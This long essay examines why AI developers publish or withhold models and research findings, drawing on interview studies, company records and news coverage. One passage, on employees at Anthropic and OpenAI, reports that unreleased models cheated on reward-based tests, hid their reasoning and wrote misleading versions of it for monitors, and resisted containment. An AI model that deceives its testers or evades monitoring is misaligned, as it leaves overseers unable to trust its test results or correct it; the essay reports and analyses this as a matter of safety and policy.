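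Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. Because the project's code was open, its members had already given up control over how others used it. An earlier study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses, refused to help with them, and banned people for discussing sexual content in its forums. Widder and colleagues chose the project because its members were willing to discuss ethics, so those members probably thought about misuse more than most deepfake developers did.

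The leaders regretted that they couldn't prevent harmful uses and blamed the software's licence. They had chosen to release their code under the GNU General Public License, a copyleft licence that reflects the free-software principle "Freedom 0", the right to run a program for any purpose. "There are no restrictions on it," one of them said. "And we can't do anything about that." Contributors now saw the choice of licence as irreversible.

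Some developers of deepfake software had considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to identify the videos as fake, but saw no point because anyone could delete these features from the code. One project leader also feared that a filter would drive users to an altered copy of the program, maintained by people with no ethical rules. Others expected deepfakes to spread whatever they did. A leader said that the people who had probably used their software to try to influence an election would otherwise have used another program.

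A moderator gave a different, practical reason for staying open, saying that closing the code would "kill the project", partly because the project would lose free help from volunteers. Both this concern and the belief that restrictions would fail favored openness, and the interviews can't show which mattered more.

One interviewee pointed out that some deepfake services that run on their owners' machines block nude pictures. But even a removable filter can deter casual misuse, as in Commey's model. The project's bans also showed that open developers can still influence people who want their help and company.

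Widder described this research for a wider audience in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022), which also explains why free-software advocates defend unrestricted use. The Open Source Initiative says that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." The Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that forbid torture. It argues that such terms would be unenforceable, and that if every developer banned something different, such as war or meat production, people would turn to proprietary software.

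The Free Software Foundation's argument is largely a prediction about the effects of licence restrictions, so evidence could weaken it. Someone who thinks freedom of use is a right might keep the same licence even if restrictions worked. Developers who cite Freedom 0 could hold either position, so an interviewer would need to ask what they would do if users could not remove a filter.

### Public alarm and public consent

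The third view Shevlane described was that talking publicly about dangerous AI threatened the field. Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to brief journalists about GPT-2 before discussing it with other scientists. They feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and lost funding, as had happened before. One researcher tweeted that overstating AI progress was "the public trust equivalent of taking on credit card debt". Another, responding to worries about surveillance, said people developing lip-reading systems for patients with impaired speech would struggle to raise money.

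Exaggeration does mislead the public, and OpenAI had a reason to seek attention because it was raising investment. But this is an argument about publicity, not about whether to release a model, since OpenAI could have withheld GPT-2 quietly. One researcher on Twitter thought OpenAI had made the right decision about the full model but explained it badly to the wrong audience. The argument also serves researchers' interests by protecting their funding, whether or not the risks are real.

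According to Tyler, a doctoral student at Cambridge, AI researchers talk about risk differently among themselves than they do in public. If this is common, public statements are a poor guide to what researchers believe.

The fourth view was that society should help decide. Salesforce said its review of CTRL drew on norms reflecting "a broad set of values from across society". Shevlane interviewed someone at the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce had consulted, and found the process was much narrower. The Partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might regret publishing the model a year later. They didn't consult the civil-society groups among the Partnership's members or recommend a decision. Salesforce answered the questions privately and told Shevlane that its answers were confidential.

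The questions may still have helped researchers notice risks they would otherwise have missed. But Salesforce can't reasonably treat its private reflection as public consent. Only the fourth view could have supported either decision, because a real public consultation might have ended in a refusal.

### Why developers of open models take part

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 language-model projects about how they worked together and why they took part. To select projects, the researchers started with 250 popular models from the Hugging Face website, noticed that community projects were missing, and added several they already knew. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which developed one of the models in the study and coordinated the BigScience project that produced another.

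Linåker and colleagues divide the developers' motives into three kinds. Social motives include wider access to AI, better coverage of neglected languages and a duty to return publicly funded work to the public. Economic motives include reputation, recruitment, lower costs and competition with larger firms. Technological motives include open science, common standards and showing that small models can perform well. Different types of organisation emphasised different motives.

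| Type of organisation | Examples | Reasons the developers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Grassroots groups | EleutherAI, BigScience, Masakhane, SpeakLeash | Access for outsiders, training for newcomers, neglected languages, open versions of closed models |
| Public and research institutes | National Library of Norway, AI Singapore, Fraunhofer IAIS | Public funding, regional languages, a shared base for local firms |
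| Companies | Meta, SCB 10X, Hugging Face | Wider use of their products, reputation, lower costs, research on small models |

The simplest reason came from the National Library of Norway's developer, who said the library releases whatever it is allowed to because "We are paid by the government, and so we should do that." A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, made the same argument about Teuken-7B, a model whose training took 800,000 hours of publicly funded computing on graphics chips. This reason, which isn't among Shevlane's four views, is about fairness to taxpayers and would apply even if the model were of little scientific interest. It doesn't fully explain why the models are released in this form, though, since people who never paid German or Norwegian taxes can download them too.

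The neglect of smaller languages motivated projects of all three kinds. Masakhane, a grassroots group of African researchers, began collecting data partly because African scientists had to pay for existing datasets in African languages. AI Singapore worked on 13 languages and dialects of Southeast Asia. The Indonesian company GoTo adapted its model to build a customer assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese.

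EleutherAI, BigScience and the project behind Teuken-7B all started out trying to recreate GPT-2 or GPT-3, which companies had kept closed. Developers supported open science on principle, but also because it gave them useful research for free. For example, outside researchers found that some pieces of text that rarely appeared in training data made models fail in strange ways, a result that was easier to check in models with public training data. A developer at the non-profit Ai2 said the finding had helped it improve its own models.

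Smaller organisations hoped that sharing would help them catch up. AI Singapore wanted to provide a base that was "70% complete" so that others could finish it for their own needs. The developer from Fraunhofer IAIS said that European groups needed to work together because Europe had no companies as large as the American ones. Developers at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, said they lacked the capacity to compete with OpenAI. Organisations that are behind lose less by giving their work away. If catching up is their main motive, they will probably become less willing to share once they are ahead.

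The reasons at SCB 10X were also mixed. Its developers wanted a model that understood Thai culture and was useful to all Thai people, and they wanted to help Thailand's technology industry grow. They also needed something cheaper and easier to customise than existing services. They observed that Thai companies like to be seen as leaders, but that nobody talks about a model that stays inside the company. A researcher could cite SCB 10X as evidence for a value, a belief about how industries grow, or a commercial interest.

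Recognition is difficult to classify, and Linåker and colleagues list it under both social and economic motives. Praise from other developers is pleasant and can also lead to a job. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) used its open models to attract researchers who might otherwise have worked in industry. The interviewee from Ant Group thought companies contributed to open projects partly to become famous.

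Commercial strategy was clearest at Meta, whose developer described promoting Llama models on devices from phones to augmented-reality glasses. EleutherAI's developer said that, unlike such companies, the non-profit didn't need to make other people dependent on it. The two organisations stand to gain different things, but some people at Meta may still have cared about openness, and some at EleutherAI may have benefited from it. Volunteers can use a well-known project to start a career, and several people from BigScience later took their code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

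The developers in this study gave more specific reasons than most of those in Shevlane's. They talked about their own funders, languages and competitors, while his interviewees talked about science and society in general. The difference probably comes from the questions as much as from the people. Shevlane asked about the risks of publication during a public dispute, so researchers explained why they shouldn't have to hold back. Linåker and colleagues asked what made people take part, which gave the developers little reason to mention misuse. A developer could easily believe both that knowledge benefits everyone and that an open model will help to attract staff.

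### What open developers keep back

People who publish weights often withhold other things. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had put generative AI models on open platforms. The interviews covered how the developers wrote the documentation, including what they disclosed about training data and risks.

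Some developers were vague about their data because it contained copyrighted material and they feared legal trouble. Others wanted to protect their business. One said that publishing a dataset might help competitors build the same product, and another worked for a company where researchers needed a vice-president's approval to share one. Linåker and colleagues also found that organisations were reluctant to share datasets that had cost a lot to prepare.

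Developers were sometimes blunt about risks as well. One asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" Another, at a start-up that sold efficient models, thought it was possible to measure bias and false statements but said the company was focusing on efficiency first.

Tang and colleagues found that people passed responsibility to others, much as Frankie had. One developer saw no need to report bias because the training data was public and other people were probably studying it. Another told users to test the model again for their own purposes. This advice was reasonable, since a model can perform differently in a new setting, but users could follow it only if they had the time and skill to run the tests.

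Some omissions had reasons other than self-interest. One developer had written at length about ethical problems and never received a comment on that section. Another said that people approved of such information but didn't find it necessary. Developers also struggled to measure bias or predict how others would use a general-purpose model. Values also affected what developers disclosed. One team that cared about less common languages documented where its model still covered them poorly.

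### Stated reasons and actual causes

Interviews are good at revealing how people reason and what options they think they have. Widder and colleagues learned from theirs that the deepfake developers thought their licence left them no choice, and hadn't seriously considered another kind. This helps explain how people who disliked a harmful use could keep improving the software that made it possible. A survey might have recorded only that the developers opposed misuse and supported open source.

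It is hard to tell from an interview whether the stated reason caused the decision. People forget, and they may later adopt a respectable explanation without meaning to deceive anyone. They may also have had several reasons, each sufficient on its own. SCB 10X might have published its model for the sake of the Thai language even if it had brought no publicity, or for the publicity even if the model had been in English. Its developers may not know which is true. Widder and colleagues caution that what people say about themselves may be a poor explanation of how they behave.

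Interviewees' answers can also depend on who might read them. Linåker and colleagues identify the organisation behind each quotation, and an employer or funder could read what was said. Tang and colleagues removed names and company details, which may be one reason their interviewees spoke more freely about competitors and weaknesses. Tang and colleagues also asked about specific pieces of documentation, and people may find it easier to be candid about a missing table than about their general principles.

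The choice of interviewees limits the conclusions further. Linåker, Widder and Tang and their colleagues all recruited people who had published something. Shevlane interviewed both people who restricted models and their critics, but his four views come only from the critics. A motive that is common among people who publish may be just as common among those who decide not to. Companies with closed models also want recognition and good staff, and some of their employees presumably care about science and neglected languages. To find out which motives affect the decision to publish, researchers would need to interview developers who had similar models and seriously considered publishing them, then compare those who did with those who didn't.

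Small samples matter less for finding the range of reasons. Linåker and colleagues stopped when further interviews no longer produced new themes, so they probably found most of the reasons that projects of this kind would offer. But a sample of 17 people is too small to show how common each reason is among thousands of developers. As with the surveys, the people interviewed aren't always the ones who decide. Where a dataset needed a vice-president's approval, only the vice-president could explain the decision.

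## Company records: OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Thinking Machines

Company executives make most of the decisions about the largest models, and they leave written records, including founding statements, tax filings, blog posts, and private emails and texts disclosed in lawsuits. These are dated, so readers can check whether a company announced a value before a decision or cited it afterwards as a justification.

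A principle announced before a decision is better evidence of a company's reasons than one announced afterward, since nobody could have invented it to excuse a decision not yet made. It isn't proof, because a company may adopt a principle expecting to profit from it. Explanations given later can also be true, since people sometimes give their real reasons only when asked.

How much a company loses by being open also depends on how it earns money. Thinking Machines, the newest of the four companies, is a start-up that Mira Murati founded after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer.

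| Company | What it mainly sells | Weights it has published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and API access | GPT-2 in 2019, the gpt-oss models in 2025 |
| Meta | Advertising | The Llama models |
| Anthropic | Subscriptions and API access to Claude | None of its Claude models |
| Thinking Machines | Tinker, a service for customising models | Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026 |

### OpenAI's early plans to share less

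OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit with no need to earn a return (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. They did not promise to publish everything and did not mention trained models.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was founded, its co-founder and research director Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on what might happen if AI improved very suddenly. As he summarised it, the article argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said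 the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that the company didn't have to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company, to show that he had never expected it to give everything away. In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before a bracketed remark in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted the whole sentence and concluded that the company's openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic.

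That conclusion goes too far, because the email gives one founder's view and because openness could attract recruits only if they valued it. But the email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent its concern about safety later to protect its products. In January 2016 the company had nothing to sell, and Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues, so he had little reason to make up the concern.

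OpenAI later stated the same expectation publicly in its charter. It said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI that April, described the charter as recently published, so OpenAI gave this warning about ten months before it announced GPT-2.

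OpenAI was also dropping its founding language about openness around this time. American non-profits file a yearly tax return with a description of their mission, which the tax authority can use to judge whether they still deserve their status. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's returns and found that the 2016 version included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which was missing from the 2018 version.

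By 2018, however, OpenAI also had a financial motive. According to OpenAI, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and decided late that year to create a for-profit company. The charter came before GPT-2 but after this decision to seek investors. Only Sutskever's email came before both GPT-2 and the decision, and it already mixed safety concerns with an interest in hiring.

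### OpenAI's private and public reasons after 2022

The lawsuit also made public an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, when Stability AI was attracting attention with its open image generator (Willison, 2026). Altman wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new groups to raise money.

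Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quoted texts between OpenAI colleagues about the company's open-source plans. Sutskever worried that the plans did not go far enough to "really hurt stability", meaning the company Stability AI. Murati wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible, and added that this would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks because of a rumour about Stability AI, saying that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

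If OpenAI had released such a model that autumn, many people would have seen it as a return to the company's founding values, but the board would have known that one aim was to weaken competitors. These messages show that commercial interest can favour openness as well as secrecy. However, they come from a lawsuit in which each side chose what to emphasise, and they record only what a few people wrote over a short period.

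In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its training method and how the company had assembled the data. In the report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at that point, but that safety would matter more as models improved. Musk later claimed in a lawsuit that the secrecy was purely commercial, according to The Decoder.

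His answer is fairly credible because it did not flatter OpenAI. The company had announced the safety reason five years earlier, but the competitive reason contradicts its 2015 statement that its research was free from financial obligations. It is almost impossible to separate the two reasons for any single omission, such as the training method, because the details that would help a business rival catch up would also help a careless developer. OpenAI might also consider the same company to be both.

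But in a Reddit Q&A in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. In August, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) called the gpt-oss models OpenAI's first open language models in five years and noted that the company had approved them partly because they were weaker than its closed ones.

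Altman announced his change of mind about six months before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's conduct changed after its stated view did, but its commercial position changed in the same month as that view, so the timing doesn't establish which of them led to the release.

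In Interconnects, Lambert assumes that every company ranks its priorities, and that outsiders can infer the ranking from what the company gives up when two of them conflict. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, he wrote that the planned open model did not change his view that the company put ChatGPT first. By his standard, outsiders could infer little about OpenAI's priorities from the release, because the company kept its best model for paying customers and gave up little by publishing a weaker one.

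OpenAI's clearest recent case of restraint involved access to a model it hosts. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that the company's 2026 principles allow for periods when it would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would include restricting access to its models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. In early September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

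OpenAI had announced this principle before it acted, and delaying a product costs money. Yet Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and had to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors that they were growing. A hacking scandal just before the sale could have cost OpenAI far more than a few weeks' revenue.

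### Meta's conditional openness

Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's fullest case for openness in a July 2024 essay published with the Llama 3.1 models. He warned against a future in which a few companies controlled AI, but he was also frank that Meta wanted to "control our own destiny" and avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology. He added that Meta did not rely on selling access to models for its income, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

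It is difficult to test whether Meta acted against its interests, since its chief executive had explained publicly why openness served them. Training the models was expensive, but Meta needed them for its own products anyway. The chief executive's concern about concentrated power may have been sincere and may even have influenced which business strategy he preferred, but the releases alone can't show this.

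In July 2025 Zuckerberg justified his new caution about open releases by citing "novel safety concerns" about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI Frontiers reported at the time that Meta had also delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. The delay is weak evidence of caution, because companies also postpone models that perform badly.

Zuckerberg had already stated the safety condition in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed in kind and release no longer seemed responsible. In 2025, he announced that he had changed his mind about whether that point was approaching, but he did not say that he had stopped valuing openness.

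Outsiders could not check this belief, because it concerned models that Meta had not yet built. Meta's interests may also have changed. A company with an ordinary model gains by giving it away if this prevents rivals from charging high prices, but a company that expects to have the best model could earn more by selling access. AI Frontiers warned that firms with other sources of income might only temporarily share expensive models without a direct return.

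Meta still publicly supports open weights, and in July 2026 it signed an industry letter asking the American government not to restrict them. Signing did not commit Meta to publishing any of its own models. Meta could sincerely want others to have the right to publish, and benefit from the models they share, while keeping its strongest models private.

### Anthropic's restrictions and the accusation of self-interest

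Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models private and has not changed direction as OpenAI did. Critics instead question whether its caution serves safety or sales.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. The recipients could use it to repair their software before similar models reached attackers. The Blaze reports that they included Cisco, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Commey's calculations support such early access when defenders can act faster than attackers can find a substitute.

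Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described his fear of such misuse in an essay that January, before the company decided to limit the release. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone it excluded, but it gained publicity and closer relationships with several very large companies, the customers it most wants. Only its own staff could judge whether a wider release would have been dangerous.

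The dispute over motives intensified in July, when reports said American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of companies signed the letter opposing the restrictions, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just observed that closed laboratories would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said this could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. PPC Land reported that some observers accused Anthropic of wanting a ban for commercial reasons.

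Amodei replied on 27 July with a statement of the company's position. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the government published the weights, since the worst model might be one it trained in secret.

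His secondary fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models would pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thought open-weight models could increase these risks because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop criminals and would only protect American AI companies from competition, which he wrote "has never been my goal".

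Amodei also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation (training one model on the answers of another) and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He supported exempting weaker models built by start-ups and universities.

Much of his disagreement with the letter's signatories concerns beliefs, which fits Whittlestone and Ovadya's suspicion that most disagreement about publication comes from beliefs. The signatories argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he expected that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

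Amodei's opposition to a ban counts against the strongest version of the accusation, because a ban would have been the simplest way to remove cheap Chinese competitors. The measures he supported could still help Anthropic. Limits on distillation would protect its investment in Claude, and chip controls would slow some of its rivals. The effect of mandatory testing would depend on the standard, since open-weight models would fail more often than closed ones if testers assumed that users would remove a model's safeguards. The danger might justify such a standard, but it would also benefit Anthropic's business.

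Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called the statement ambiguous. The statement also doesn't explain why Anthropic keeps the weights of its old models private if harmless open-weight models are a public good. Publishing a Claude model weaker than existing open-weight models would add little risk of misuse, so that risk explains the decision much less well than commercial secrecy or fear of speeding up other developers. Secrecy could be a reason because an old model might reveal methods that Anthropic still uses.

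A company can also benefit from a model that it doesn't sell. In August Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and producing data. It told Axios that it often trains exploratory models with no intention of releasing them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A model's contribution to Anthropic's own work therefore reduces what the company gives up by withholding it.

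That same month, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

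The pause is better evidence of a value than the Mythos restriction, because Anthropic had by then sold shares to the public and was holding back its newest products from most customers. The sacrifice is hard to measure, however, since Anthropic kept selling its existing models. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had found those models near the top of most independent rankings, with business customers still paying premium prices. A company in that position loses less by waiting than one trying to catch up.

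Anthropic suffered a more obvious loss in a dispute over how a customer could use its models. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that when the company refused the Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but that principle concerned military use, so the episode can't explain why Anthropic withholds weights.

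OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful comparison because they have similar models, face similar evidence of misuse and compete for investors. Each limited access to a model that was very good at hacking, which suggests that the facts, or their shared interests, mattered more there than any difference in values. But OpenAI published the weights of a weaker model, gpt-oss, and signed the July letter, while Anthropic did neither. This could reflect Anthropic's greater caution, but the companies also have different customers. OpenAI has a huge number of ordinary ChatGPT users, who are unlikely to download weights. Anthropic depends more on businesses, which could run an open model themselves.

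### Thinking Machines and the most open option

In 2025, Thinking Machines promised on its website to share technical posts, papers and code, under the heading "Science is better when shared". It did not mention publishing weights there.

On 10 July 2026 Thinking Machines published a longer statement of its values, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It says that a few laboratories shouldn't decide how every AI behaves, because people's knowledge and values are spread across society. It adds that even a well-run centre of control could be captured by someone who wanted power. Thinking Machines therefore wanted organisations to own their models and change the weights, and said its business would benefit when customers did this.

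Five days later it released Inkling, its first model. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) described a system that has 975 billion parameters, handles text, images, audio and video, and comes with a permissive licence. He found almost nothing of interest in the documentation of its training data. Inkling is therefore an open-weight model but not open-source AI in the stricter sense, although the company had stressed that people should understand how others make AI.

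The dates are only limited evidence that the stated values led to the release. The July statement came five days before the release. A company decides to publish a model of this size earlier than that, so the statement probably came after the decision, and the company may have written it partly to introduce the product. The 2025 promise to share research is earlier but less specific.

Thinking Machines explained its rule for releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July, after Inkling was out. It said that at each step it would "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The company asks whether the model is safe, including after somebody removes its safeguards, and whether society has adequate defences against misuse. If the answer is uncertain, it can begin with monitored API access or give the model to selected defenders, and publish the weights later if the evidence improves.

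Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines mainly considered its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add to that already posed by existing open-weight models. The company tested the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects and its ability to apply that knowledge, and fine-tuned it to see how harmful it could become. Four outside organisations also tested it before release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It withheld the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that too.

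Thinking Machines published the rule as a justification after its decision on Inkling, though the tests behind the rule came earlier. The rule also covers the company's next models, for which it was announced in advance. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was already training more powerful successors, so outsiders will be able to compare its conduct with the rule.

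The rule combines a preference for the most open option, which is a value, with a belief about what the evidence supports. It also contains a less obvious value judgement about the burden of proof, that weights should stay private until somebody shows that release is reasonably safe. AI Frontiers published the opposite view, that developers should be free to release powerful models unless there is good evidence of unacceptable risk. Both sides could read the same inconclusive tests and reach opposite decisions, each believing it had followed the evidence.

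Thinking Machines gave up relatively little by publishing Inkling. It admitted that stronger models existed, so it would have struggled to charge high prices for access. According to Axios, it was betting that businesses would prefer a model they could customise, and it offered Inkling for fine-tuning on Tinker from the first day. It had also benefited from other developers' openness, since the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

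Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and in 2026 she released a model's weights. Her values may have changed very little. Her texts from 2022 already expressed a wish to reach as many people as possible, along with a wish to reduce competition. At that time she helped run a company that wanted to keep its lead, while in 2026 she ran one that was trying to attract customers away from the leaders. That change in interests could explain her different choices even if she had always cared about access.

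### Employees who doubt that their companies can release safely

A company's official position can hide serious disagreement among its staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

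These employees were worried about ordinary hosted access, which Anthropic and OpenAI usually present as the safer alternative to publishing weights, and their fears went beyond misuse. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and capable models increasingly find ways to cheat. According to Mills, some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If a model can deceive its testers, a company can't rely on good test results when it decides what to release. That is a problem for Amodei's proposal and Thinking Machines' rule, which both depend on test results.

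Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would also give a few companies sole access to the most powerful AI, which OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to avoid.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. Six days later, Amodei announced the pause in general releases. The article may have influenced the timing, but the spokesperson had already mentioned a delay in training, so the company was considering such steps before the article appeared.

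Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many employees share their view or whether they work on the models in question. Other evidence suggests that concern is fairly common. Willison reported that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a public letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for government help in developing ways to slow AI progress deliberately. A signer could still think the current models were safe to sell.

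Employees who own shares in their company would probably gain from more releases, so their objections go against their financial interests. Anonymous sources also get no public credit for speaking out. This makes the dissent better evidence of sincere concern than a company's own announcement of caution, but it doesn't establish whether the employees differ from executives in values or in beliefs. Mills reported complaints about both. Some employees feared executives would put profit before safety, and others thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

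Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, offered a different explanation. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he did not think the company was cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition with other laboratories and between the United States and China would eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) after the resignation gave a similar explanation, citing commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors, and added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. If he is right about his colleagues, some of the people closest to these decisions are releasing models they would prefer to hold back, because they expect a rival to release something similar.

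## Decisions to publish or withhold research findings

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and revoke their access. Nobody has that control over a published research finding. Its authors can't tell who is applying it or take it back, and a reader may be able to pass it on in a sentence.

In 2020, OpenAI could restrict access to GPT-3 but not what readers did with the paper about it or with its papers on how models improve with scale. Shevlane learned that OpenAI had delayed these papers because staff feared they would speed up AI progress more than they would improve safety. Leahy told him that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper. Leahy compared GPT-3 to the atomic bomb, saying the bomb's only real secret was that it was possible.

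Robin, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that staff routinely asked what a paper might lead to, but that the arguments were abstract and hard to settle. The scaling papers, for example, might make the field more rigorous, which could help safety, or they might lead governments to spend heavily and race. The researchers also had a career interest in publishing them. When the arguments are this inconclusive, the decision depends largely on whether the community publishes or withholds by default.

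### Alignment research and private results

In November 2018 MIRI, the group whose researcher later persuaded Leahy to keep his model private, abandoned the academic norm of publishing by default. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to improve safety. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work.

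MIRI was trying to understand at a basic level how very capable AI systems would reason and pursue goals. Soares feared that this understanding could help people build such systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. He also wanted researchers to be free to follow an idea without asking whether it was safe to share or having to explain it to outsiders.

The main drawback of keeping research private was the loss of outside criticism. The Partnership on AI warns that a lack of openness can lead to groupthink and makes it harder for researchers to get feedback and correct errors. In late 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders thought the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Because most of the work was private, outsiders could hardly judge whether the approach was wrong or the team had given up too soon, and another group could repeat the same mistakes.

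MIRI's policy is fairly good evidence that it was sincerely concerned about harm. The institute had no product to protect, and the policy gave the donors and recruits it depended on less work to judge it by. But the policy also rested on beliefs, including that MIRI's ideas were powerful enough to be dangerous. Someone equally concerned about safety who thought the ideas were unlikely to help anyone build AI would have published them and accepted the criticism.

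A similar argument developed over interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its answers. Its purpose is largely safety, since someone who could follow a model's reasoning might catch it deceiving people. But an engineer who understands why a model works may also see how to build a better one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for example, described a mechanism called an "induction head", which looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. In 2022 a team based mainly at Stanford designed a new kind of language model partly by testing it on small tasks inspired by this mechanism.

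By 2023 Soares was encouraging interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance what AI can do. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan replied to such concerns in a forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They thought there was no general answer, but suggested that researchers show the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

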